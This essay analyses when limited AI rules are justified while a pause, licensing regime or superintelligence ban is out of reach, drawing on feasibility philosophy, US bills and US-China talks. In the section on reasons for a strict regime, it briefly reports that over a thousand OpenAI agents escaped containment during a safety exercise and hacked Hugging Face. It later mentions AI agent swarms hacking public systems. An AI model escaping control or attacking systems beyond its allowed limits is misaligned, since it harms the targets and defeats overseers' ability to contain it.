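# Is Step-by-Step AI Regulation Justified When a Pause or Global Licensing Is Out of Reach?

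## The question, the strict regimes and the steps on offer

Step-by-step regulation of artificial intelligence means passing limited rules one at a time, either in place of a much stricter regime or on the way to one. For example, a legislator might think governments should halt work on the most powerful AI systems until someone can show how to control them, but no bill to do that has the votes. The bill on the floor would require AI companies to let outside auditors examine their safety work and to report serious incidents to a government agency, but it would let them keep building. The legislator can vote for it, vote against it, or try to delay it in the hope of something stronger.

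Advisers and campaign groups face the same choice when they decide what to recommend or endorse. The *strict regime* is the demanding end-state that someone regards as best, and a *step* is a weaker measure on offer while that regime is unavailable. The question is when a person who wants the strict regime, but cannot get it for now, is justified in supporting a particular step. Someone who thinks a pause would be a mistake can follow the reasoning just as well, because the goal is treated as an assumption.

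### Three claims about a step

People who defend a step usually make one of three claims, and they often shift between them. The first is that the step is good in itself, meaning that things go better with it than without it even if no further law follows. The second is that it brings the strict regime closer. The third is that it is the strongest policy in the *feasible set*, the policies that identified actors could bring about within a stated period, given the constraints on them.

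Any of these can be true without the others. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that government and industry build test sites and a fully verifiable data centre, so that outsiders could one day check what AI chips are doing. These would not make any present model safer, but a verified pause would need such tools. An audit law might do the reverse, catching careless testing this year while persuading voters that Congress has dealt with the matter. A measure can also be worthless even if it is the most anyone can get.

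A little arithmetic shows how the first two claims pull against each other. Let Q be the value of the *status quo policy*, the policy that stays in force if the new proposal fails. Let S be the value of the step and R the value of the strict regime. Let p be the chance of eventually getting the strict regime if the step fails, and p′ the chance if it passes. The expected gain from passing the step is then

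(1 − p′)(S − Q) + (p′ − p)(R − Q).

The left-hand term measures the good the step does in itself, and the right-hand term measures its effect on the chances of the strict regime. Suppose a legislator sets Q at 0, S at 5 and R at 100, and thinks that passing the step would cut the chance of the strict regime from 10% to 4%. The sum is 4.8 − 6, or −1.2, so the legislator should vote no even though the step is good in itself. A colleague who agrees about everything else but values the strict regime at 20 gets 4.8 − 1.2, or 3.6, and should vote yes. Nobody can estimate such chances to the nearest percentage point, and the formula ignores how long the strict regime would take to arrive. Still, it shows why the keenest supporters of a pause can be the most suspicious of a modest bill. The formula compares passing the step only with keeping the status quo. If a better bill could also pass, the step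 would have to beat that bill too, which is why the claim that nothing stronger is available still matters.

### What people mean by a strict regime

All the strict regimes target *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model acquires its abilities during training, which uses enormous amounts of computing. Drafters of rules favor thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, because a developer can estimate that number before the run begins.

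One family of proposals calls for a verified international pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run above 10^24 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need the coalition's approval and would train under monitoring. Smaller runs would need no permission. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already public when they wrote, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, or about four times the ceiling.

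Verification in this scheme relies mainly on monitoring chips. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised processors, which few factories can make, so the coalition would locate the existing stock, track new production and inspect how owners use the chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a common AI chip; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. Limits on computing alone would not be enough, because better algorithms let a small training run achieve what once took a large one, so the draft also restricts research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might check compliance with those research restrictions. Under such a halt, a company could keep serving its existing models, but its staff would have to stop work on frontier capabilities.

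The insistence on both powers reflects the concern that China would catch up if only the United States paused. Scher and colleagues guess that an American pause on its own might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set a similar condition in December 2026, supporting a pause only if it is global and verifiable and includes China. Beijing replied two days later by calling for global regulation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Says Supports Global Framework to Ensure AI Safety* (2026), but that falls short of agreeing to stop.

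Under a global licence for frontier training, any developer may train above the line once it has satisfied an authority, whereas under a pause nobody may do so until the parties lift it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says developers must "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they have sufficient alignment (a system's goals match what its makers intend), control and oversight. A global licence would need either one such authority for the world or national ones bound to a common standard. The authority would also need something to inspect, and Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If no developer can pass the test, a licence has the same effect as a pause. The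 draft treaty combines the two, since its middle band is a licensing scheme within a pause.

The remaining strict regimes are legal bans on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Unlike a pause, which is defined by an amount of computing, a ban is defined by the kind of system it prohibits. Some bans are permanent, while others could be lifted under certain conditions. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement, quoted by Scher and colleagues, asking for a prohibition until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and strong public support.

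### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would impose a permanent ban, and it also contains a pause and a licence. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on September 23, 2026. In March, Sanders had proposed a Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards.

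The September bill would prohibit anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that the bill defines this as any system that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The definition had changed since the sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), which covered systems that merely "match" human performance "across a broad range" of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

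A second prohibition in the bill may matter more in practice. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" characteristics, traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can already automate research and hack into computers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reasonably concludes that, on that description, the bill would outlaw systems that frontier labs are developing now. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, which can also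 be true, but its reach is not limited to systems in the distant future.

The pause would cover systems whose training takes at least 10^25 operations, ten times the threshold in the draft treaty. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. An administration that disliked the law could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or shorten it by writing minimal rules. Afterwards, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release.

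The department would be cabinet-level, with an advisory board of experts. According to the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, it would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not have to wait for them. In this respect, the Act differs from the draft treaty and from Amodei's position.

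The bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). By November, within two months of introducing this strict regime, Casar was considering a smaller step, a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI), which might attract some Republicans, according to Reason.

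### Reasons for and against wanting one

The argument for a strict regime starts with the risk of irreversible harm. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and nobody yet knows how to align a system much smarter than its makers. A company that fears this outcome gains little by stopping alone, so only a rule that binds everyone would help. Recent failures of control lend the worry some support. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The episode came to light in July 2026, and Sanders' office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. But a halt gives up medical and economic benefits for as long as it lasts. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would surrender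 the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors, impose costs on industry and open some routes to authoritarian abuse. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is open to a temporary pause and wants an AI agency, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he rejects a permanent, unilateral ban. He argues that it is too broad, is certain to leave the United States behind, is naive about how hard it is to measure machine ability, and focuses too much on hypothetical dangers at the expense of present ones. The strength of each side's case depends largely on the chance of catastrophe without a halt and the chance that rivals would really stop, and informed people differ widely on both.

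### The kinds of step

Most steps fall into a few types. A single bill can combine several of them, as the three main federal proposals on frontier AI from late 2026 do.

- Transparency duties make a developer publish its safety plans, its test results or both.
- Audits send in an outside examiner to check whether the developer did what it said.
- Incident reporting obliges a developer to tell an agency when a system causes serious harm or escapes its controls.
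- Government testing has officials measure dangerous capabilities for themselves; the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Department of Energy a programme for this.
- Powers to block a release let a regulator keep a finished model off the market.
- Limits on the pace of development restrict how fast capabilities may grow, for instance by requiring a wait before one model helps to build the next.

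Voluntary guidance is weaker than any of these. Two House members proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act on the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban. The act would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines on deploying AI agents safely, but Common Dreams points out that companies could ignore them.

The steps on the list differ in who decides whether a developer goes ahead. Publication, audits, reports and tests inform outsiders but leave that decision to the developer, while a blocking power or a pace limit gives it to the state. A regulator can refuse a release only after the model exists, when its developer may already be using it internally. A blocking power therefore leaves most of the problem unaddressed for anyone who fears the training of a dangerous system more than its sale.

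### What the step is up against

Calling a step good in itself means comparing it with the status quo, which usually includes some commitments or laws already. If a federal audit bill fails, companies' own safety promises remain, and so do state laws such as California's, which calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

Federal law can override state law, which is called *preemption*. A federal *floor* sets a minimum and leaves states free to be stricter, while a *ceiling* stops them from going further. Some bills would remove state rules before a full federal regime exists to replace them. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) would impose a temporary moratorium on certain state laws that restrict AI models. An audit bill that includes a ceiling could leave people in a strict state with less protection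 than if the bill had failed, even though a legislator who compares it with no regulation at all will call it progress.

### The order of judgement

A legislator's judgements depend on one another, so it helps to take them in order. The first is whether the strict regime is really out of reach, because if it is not, a step may waste the chance to enact it. If it is, the legislator needs to know what is blocking it, since a shortage of votes and a constitutional bar call for different remedies. Only then can the legislator compare the step with a definite set of alternatives. Under economists' theorem of the second best, adopting part of an ideal policy is not necessarily an improvement when the rest is missing. The comparison therefore depends on predicting how frontier developers will respond to a partial rule and how its passage will affect later votes. Both predictions can be checked against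 earlier step-by-step regimes. After that the legislator can decide whether to act now or hold out, how to draft the step so that a later legislature can strengthen it, and whether to publicly support a measure that he or she thinks inadequate.

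## Test whether the strict regime is really out of reach

A senator who calls a pause on frontier AI impossible may mean that the votes are missing this session, that China would never agree, or that nobody could check compliance. He may also mean that he doesn't want one. Different evidence bears on each claim, and some obstacles would last much longer than others.

The claim that a strict regime is out of reach can be checked once the speaker says who cannot establish it, by what date, and why. For example, "Congress cannot pass a pause before its term ends in January 2027, because House leaders will not schedule a vote" could turn out to be false. "A pause is politically impossible" is much harder to refute, because the speaker can always attribute a later success to changed circumstances.

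### For whom, and by when

The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith offers a definition of feasibility that requires these details. In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, she argues that an outcome is feasible if and only if, within the relevant period, some agent can take an action that has a positive probability of bringing it about. An agent can be a person or an organised group, but not a crowd. Her example is a vineyard whose grapes will soon rot. A fruit-pickers' union could bring in the harvest because it has a way of deciding what its members will do, which unorganised individuals lack even if there are enough of them to do the work.

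Congress resembles the union in this respect, but the world's governments do not. Each government could take actions that would add up to a global halt if all the others did the same. Lawford-Smith does not think this is enough to call goals such as global carbon neutrality feasible, because it ignores how hard it is to get countries to act together. The claim "We should pause AI" also ignores this difficulty. Brennan and Southwood (2007) point out in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* that people who say "we ought to" often have some particular "they" in mind.

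Whether the strict regime is out of reach also depends on who is acting. Lawford-Smith observes that Kim Jong-un could easily let North Koreans leave, while Australia can do little to take them in unless he does. Similarly, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the election. That was a real obstacle for a member of the minority party, but Johnson could not cite his own decision as evidence that he was unable to act.

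Whether a policy is feasible depends on the date, because some actions make others possible later. An Australian who has not registered cannot vote today, but she can register and vote at the next election. Likewise, a government that cannot verify a pause today may be able to in a few years if it pays for the research now. "Infeasible by 2027" and "infeasible by 2032" are therefore separate claims, and whether the second is true depends partly on what people do in the meantime.

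### Hard and soft constraints

In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about. They turn this into two tests, which Hamlin (2017) quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways*. Under the binary test, an outcome is feasible only if bringing it about is compatible with every *hard constraint*, such as the laws of logic and physics. Under the scalar test, one outcome is more feasible than another if an agent who tries for it is more likely to succeed, given the *soft constraints*, which are the economic, institutional and cultural facts that make success less likely without ruling it out.

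Lawford-Smith writes both tests as conditional probabilities. With O for the outcome and A for an action that some agent could take:

- O is feasible in the binary sense if and only if P(O | A) > 0 for at least one A.
- The degree of feasibility of O is P(O | A) for the best available A.

Almost any policy, including a global pause, passes the binary test because it breaks no law of physics. Lawford-Smith accepts this and concludes that in politics we mostly need the scalar measure, as one consideration alongside how good the outcome would be and how risky the attempt is. A very good outcome can be worth pursuing even at odds that may be too low to justify the effort for a small improvement.

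Some hard constraints are temporary. For example, a person who knows only one language cannot give a speech in another tonight. Verification may be a constraint of this kind. If inspectors have no reliable way to tell what a data centre is computing, governments cannot achieve a verified pause this year, even if they are willing to cooperate. Voting thresholds and constitutional rules are soft constraints on this classification, because people made them and can change them. But changing them can be so slow that a legislator planning for next spring may reasonably treat them as fixed.

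### Unable or unwilling

Brennan and Southwood explain why a low chance of something happening does not make it infeasible. They imagine a father so lazy that on Saturday he will almost certainly stay in bed instead of watching his daughter's hockey game. He would get there if he tried, but someone with no medical training who attempts brain surgery will fail however hard they try. Brennan and Southwood therefore define feasibility as a reasonable probability of success conditional on trying.

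On this definition, a pause may be unlikely because the people with the power to enact it would probably fail, or because they probably won't try. Suppose the president and the leaders of both chambers would have a 60% chance of enacting a pause if they made a serious attempt, there is a 5% chance that they will attempt it, and nobody else can do it without them. The pause is then 60% feasible for those leaders and 3% likely. Concluding from the 3% that they can't enact a pause would mistake reluctance for inability. A campaigner who holds out for a pause because it is 60% feasible makes a more dangerous mistake, since she is relying on people who will probably never try. The formula for judging a step uses the chance of eventually getting the strict regime, so we should enter the likelihood rather than the feasibility.

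Lawford-Smith holds that an agent's own lack of motivation does not make an outcome less feasible for that agent, but other people's does, because it is part of the circumstances in which the agent acts. She adopts this rule so as not to let people "off the moral hook". Needing great effort does not make an outcome less feasible either. A man might have to spend all his time and money staging his wife's favourite opera to save their marriage, and it would still be feasible for him. Similarly, a senator who expects to lose his seat if he votes for a pause is still able to vote for it.

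The conditional account is weakest when someone would succeed if he tried but cannot bring himself to try. Lawford-Smith makes an exception for severe phobias, addictions and the like. Southwood and Gilabert (2016) examine one defence of the account against this problem and argue that it either leaves the account open to obvious counterexamples or does not solve the problem.

### The feasibility frontier

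The political philosopher David Wiens thinks the conditional account leaves out too much about motives and resources. His *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier* starts from the production possibility frontier in economics, the limit of what an economy can produce from its labour, materials and machines. He adds technology, institutional capacity and political will to these inputs. On his account, an outcome is feasible only if people could assemble enough of these resources to produce it. They can invest what they have or convert one kind into another, for instance by using political will to create an agency that makes later cooperation easier. But conversion has limits, and resources used for one purpose are unavailable for others.

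They also have to meet all the requirements together. Wiens imagines a goal that needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million. Being able to reach each of these separately is not enough, because reaching one may use up what another needs. Hamlin calls the corresponding property of a set of actions *co-feasibility*. A verified pause needs votes in Congress, China's consent and a working inspection system, all at the same time. A president might win over doubtful senators by promising to be tough on Beijing and lose China's consent as a result.

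Wiens also counts limits on what people can be motivated to do as limits on what is feasible, though he doesn't claim that people can only do what they actually choose. Some of these limits are not moral failings. When the stakes are high and nobody can be sure that others will cooperate, well-meaning but cautious people may be unable to make the first move. He suggests that international economic cooperation broke down between the world wars for this reason. This example fits an AI pause better than the lazy father does, because a government that would gladly stop if its rival stopped lacks assurance, and urging it to try harder won't provide that. Better inspection tools might, so a step that funds them could enlarge the feasible set.

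Wiens thinks it is confused to say, as people often do when defending a step, that the strict regime is infeasible now but will become feasible later. If a long series of steps would lead to the regime, it already meets his condition for feasibility, and the speaker can deny only that anyone could reach it by a given date. He also doubts that anyone can locate the feasibility frontier with confidence beyond the medium term, because too many variables interact and early choices close off later ones. This doubt applies equally to the official who says a pause will never happen and the campaigner who is sure that an audit law leads towards one. Estimates of what a legislature could do over the next year or two involve fewer unknowns and deserve more weight.

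### Professor Procrastinate

Suppose, then, that a legislature could adopt a pause but will not. Philosophers have argued about cases like this since the 1970s, usually through the story of Professor Procrastinate. In Chung's (2019) version, from *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*, an editor invites the professor to review a book. He is the best person for the job, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. The second best is that he declines, and the worst is that he accepts but never writes it, because then the book gets no review. If he accepted, he would keep putting the review off and never write it.

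The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original case to Holly Smith and describes two main verdicts. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best series of acts he *can* perform. Actualists hold that he ought to decline, because what *would* happen if he accepted is worse than what would happen if he declined.

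The possibilist tells Procrastinate to say yes, even though the book will then go without a review. The actualist seems to let him escape a duty by being unreliable. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes a reply from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who defended actualism in 1986. They hold that Procrastinate ought to say no, and that he also ought to say yes and then write. He cannot do both, but they deny that this is a contradiction. On their view, he ought to say no only because he would not write. If he did say yes and write, that reason would disappear, and he would have done everything he ought to do. They add, in a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), that the options to compare depend on the question being asked.

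Now suppose Congress has time for only one AI bill, and a pause really would be best. It could shelve an audit bill and pass the pause. It could pass the audit bill, which is second best. Or it could shelve the audit bill, argue about the pause until the session ends, and pass nothing. This last outcome is the worst, and it is what would happen if Congress shelved the audit bill. A possibilist concludes that Congress ought to shelve the audit bill and pass the pause. An actualist concludes that it ought to pass the audit bill. But an actualist who follows Jackson and Pargetter will add that Congress also ought to shelve the audit bill and pass the pause, so both this actualist and the possibilist think Congress falls short if it settles for audits.

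David Estlund argues in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011) that if justice requires something of people, their unwillingness to do it does not cancel the requirement. A demanding standard can be correct even when there is little hope that people will meet it. So if safety requires a pause, an audit law is inadequate even if Congress refuses to pass anything stronger.

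An adviser to Congress faces a different choice, because she controls what she recommends but not how anyone votes. She can't pass a pause herself. If recommending one would lead Congress to shelve the audit bill and pass nothing, the possibilist and the actualist will both tell her to recommend the audit bill, even though they disagree about what Congress should do. Their disagreement applies to her if the obstacle is her own later conduct. Suppose she means to back the audit bill now and campaign for a pause afterwards, but would in fact move on to other things as soon as the bill passed. Then she is in Procrastinate's position. A campaign group is in the same position if it calls a measure a first step but has no plan for a second.

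An ordinary legislator is in nearly the same position as an adviser, since he has one vote and can't command his 534 colleagues. Either can fairly argue that Congress won't pass the strict regime. The leaders who decide what comes to a vote are closer to the position of Congress itself, so the argument is a poor one from them because the refusal is their own.

A legislature can also neglect its preparations until it is unable to do what it was once only unwilling to do. Brennan and Southwood give the example of Adams, who promises to meet Brown at six but goes to a five o'clock film 65 minutes away. By 5:45, it is pointless to tell him to be there at six, but a sensible friend would scold him and tell him to phone and apologise. A government that never paid for inspection tools is in the same position. It is pointless to advise it to run a verified pause tomorrow, but voters can blame it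 for the neglect and demand that it start funding the tools.

### How far Congress moved in six months

A constraint that looks solid can shift within one legislative session. On June 4, 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have preempted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The office of Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that this would turn a floor into a ceiling. His group was already running ads in Trahan's home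 state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

By early December, the main federal proposals no longer suspended state laws, though an adviser reading that draft in June might have concluded that any serious federal bill would have to. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

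In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products posed existential risks. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill to create a federal testing programme, citing recent hacks of public systems by swarms of AI agents. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce another bill within days. Solender notes that the parties most often work together in crises. After the January 6 attack and the pandemic, Congress passed large infrastructure and semiconductor bills and the first major gun safety law in decades.

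In the same weeks, however, Johnson warned against smothering American innovation, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. None of the December proposals has become law. A stronger text also does not show that a bill has more votes, because sponsors can strengthen a bill by giving up on colleagues who wanted it weaker. Three Republicans put their names to the June draft, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Still, what some members were willing to propose changed over the six months, which is evidence that the political limits on AI law are less firm than they looked in June. This is only indirect evidence about a pause, because none of the three proposals would impose one.

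### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Opponents of a pause often say that China would never accept limits. Trump seemed to confirm this in mid-September when he wrote, in the post Solender quotes, that President Xi had just announced China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. After a summit that same month, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

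Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement.

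Each government can truthfully say that the other's reluctance limits what it can achieve, but it cannot use its own reluctance as an excuse. The talks matter because the two countries do not yet form an agent in Lawford-Smith's sense. A standing dialogue could become the kind of joint procedure that distinguishes a fruit-pickers' union from a set of unorganised individuals, and an incident channel would give officials practice in sharing awkward information. A verified pause would also need an agreed limit on training, access for inspectors and a response to cheating, and the leaders announced none of these in Shenzhen. Beijing seems willing to discuss restraint, but there is little evidence so far that it will soon admit inspectors to its data centres.

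As of December 2026, a pause before this Congress ends is out of reach for anyone outside the congressional leadership, and a verified pause with China during 2027 looks very unlikely. Nobody has good grounds for a confident estimate of the chances for 2030. A legislator voting on a step in the coming months can reasonably treat the strict regime as unavailable for that vote, but not permanently.

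### Signs that someone has misjudged a constraint

The clearest sign that someone is overrating a constraint is that they could remove it themselves. Another is that they don't say how long it will last, because people tend to slide from "not this year" to "never". If party leaders have never counted votes for a pause and no president has sent Beijing a draft agreement, the lack of progress is weak evidence of what an attempt would achieve. An estimate of what is feasible may also be out of date if it was made before the last serious AI incident. Groups seldom buy advertisements against a measure they think has no chance, so the campaign in Trahan's state is good evidence that her critics thought preemption could pass.

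People underrate constraints when their plans depend on a "we" that has no way of making decisions, or when they show that each requirement can be met but don't ask whether all of them can be met together. They make a similar error when they treat a friendly phrase from a summit as consent to inspections, or set a date for a pause that depends on tools nobody has built.

Hope also distorts estimates. Brennan and Southwood retell the philosopher John Broome's story of a sick man who recovers faster the more optimistic he is. He always recovers one day later than he expects to, so he does best to believe something slightly false. Campaigners can be in the same position, since people may work harder for a pause if they think it is close. Whether a campaigner should encourage that belief is a question about honesty, but a legislator deciding how to vote should discount it. Officials who dislike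 a pause have an incentive to make it sound hopeless. It helps to ask both groups for a probability and a date, and what they would expect to see by next summer if they were wrong.

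## Find the rules that block reform or lock it in

Whether a proposal has enough votes depends on the voting rule. A pause backed by 55 of 100 members would fail in the US Senate but pass in a chamber that decides by simple majority. Three kinds of legal rule affect the chance of getting the strict regime. Voting rules set how much agreement a change requires. Content limits make some policies unlawful or expensive, however many people vote for them. Lock-in rules protect a policy once it is in force, even a weak one. In the formula for judging a step, voting rules and content limits lower p, the chance of getting the strict regime if the step fails. Lock-in rules that come with the step lower p′, the chance if the step passes.

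### How many people have to agree

The figures below assume that every member votes.

| Decision | Support needed | Smallest group that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a US Senate filibuster | 60 of 100 senators | 41 senators |
| Overriding a presidential veto | Two thirds of each chamber | 34 senators or 146 representatives |
| Approving a US treaty | Two thirds of the Senate | 34 senators |
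| Amending the US Constitution (usual route) | Two thirds of each chamber, then 38 states | 34 senators, 146 representatives or 13 states |
| Changing the EU's founding treaties | All 27 member states | One state |
| Passing a UN Security Council resolution | Nine of 15 members and no veto | One of the five permanent members |

An American law imposing a pause or a licence would need 60 votes in the Senate to end a *filibuster*, the blocking of a bill by prolonging debate. It would then need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. A treaty with China would bypass the House but need 67 senators, and the treaty banning all nuclear tests fell far short of that threshold in 1999. A constitutional amendment under Article V would be needed only if courts held that the Constitution forbids the policy itself.

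The filibuster is the easiest of these barriers to remove because it is only a Senate rule. Simple majorities removed it for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017, and a majority could do the same for AI bills. If a majority of senators favour a pause but keep the 60-vote rule, they are choosing the rule over the pause. They may have good reasons, since without the rule the next majority could repeal the pause just as easily.

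Congress can already avoid the filibuster on taxes and spending by using a budget procedure called reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. But the Senate excludes provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, so Congress might be able to tax large training runs this way but almost certainly couldn't impose a licensing requirement.

The European Union could tighten its AI Act without unanimous agreement among its members. It passed the Act in 2024 by the ordinary procedure, which requires the approval of the European Parliament and of at least 15 governments representing 65% of the population, and it could amend the Act the same way. Unanimity would become a barrier if a strict regime had to cover military and intelligence systems, because the treaties leave national security to each member.

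The Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member, as it did in 2004 when it required all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction out of terrorists' hands. The United States and China both have vetoes, so the Council cannot force a pause on the two countries where it would matter most. But if the five permanent members agreed to a pause, the Council could extend it to the other 188 UN members without waiting for each to sign a treaty.

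### High thresholds also protect what passes

*Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?* (Stephenson 2013) shows that dividing legislative power makes laws harder to repeal, which complicates the usual assumption that it makes laws rarer and more moderate. In the paper's model, a party in power can pass a statute in the form it likes best or soften it to hurt the other party less. Supporters of pollution limits, for instance, could rewrite the law to spare producers of dirty coal, even though this would leave them somewhat worse off. One reason to soften a law is to make opponents less eager to repeal it, and that reason is weaker when repeal is already difficult.

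Suppose a strict AI law would be worth 10 to its supporters if it lasted, and a softened version would be worth 7. If a simple majority can repeal either law, the strict one might have a 40% chance of surviving the next change of power and the softened one 80%. Their expected values are then 4 and 5.6, so the supporters should compromise. If repeal instead needs the agreement of several institutions, the chances might rise to 80% and 90%. The expected values become 8 and 6.3, so supporters who briefly control every institution should pass the strict law.

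Stephenson says it is hard to tell in general which effect will be larger. He thinks that under plausible conditions, an American-style system will produce long quiet periods and occasional bursts of extreme legislation. The rule that blocks a pause today would therefore help keep one in place if Congress passed it after a disaster. It would protect a weak law in the same way.

Baker and Gilbert (2025), in *Rational Gridlock*, defend gridlock because it leads advocates to propose more moderate reforms. In their model, voters do best with two lawmaking institutions that must agree, even though the two differ from each other and from the median voter. The institutions reject some reforms that the median voter wants, but advocates have to make more centrist proposals to get anything through. The result depends on how the harm of failing to change the law compares with the benefit of moderation.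 Anyone who thinks that the absence of an AI law carries a real risk of catastrophe should rate that harm far higher than for an ordinary reform. Someone who mainly fears a hasty, overbroad ban has more reason to value the delay.

### Is training a model a kind of speech?

If Congress passed a strict regime, developers would probably challenge it under the First Amendment. American courts are especially hostile to *prior restraints*, rules that make people get permission before they speak, and a licence to train or release a model could look like one. The government would answer that a training run is an industrial process and that a limit on the number of arithmetic operations it uses is unrelated to the content of the model's output.

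The closest precedents concern ordinary software. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held in Bernstein v. Department of Justice that requiring a licence to export encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. Programmers read source code to learn from one another. Nobody learns much by reading billions of model weights, the numbers that training produces, so weights seem to have a weaker claim to protection than source code.

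On this reasoning, a cap on computing is the easiest part of a strict regime to defend. A ban on publishing weights would be harder, and limits on what researchers may publish would be hardest. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute includes restrictions on research. Ratifying it would not remove the constitutional problem, because American courts do not let a treaty override constitutional rights. The government has won such a case at least once, in 1979, when a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. But the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court settled the question.

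Most rulings on AI and speech so far have been about content. Federal courts blocked a California law on election deepfakes in 2024 and Hawaii's in January 2026, reasoning that such broad laws could discourage parody and satire, according to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) in *Mapping AI Policy*. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The deepfake rulings are weak evidence of how courts would treat a limit on training, because those laws restricted what people could say about elections. Congress has never enacted a training licence or a pause, so courts have not tested whether either would be a prior restraint. Whether model weights are speech is also untested.

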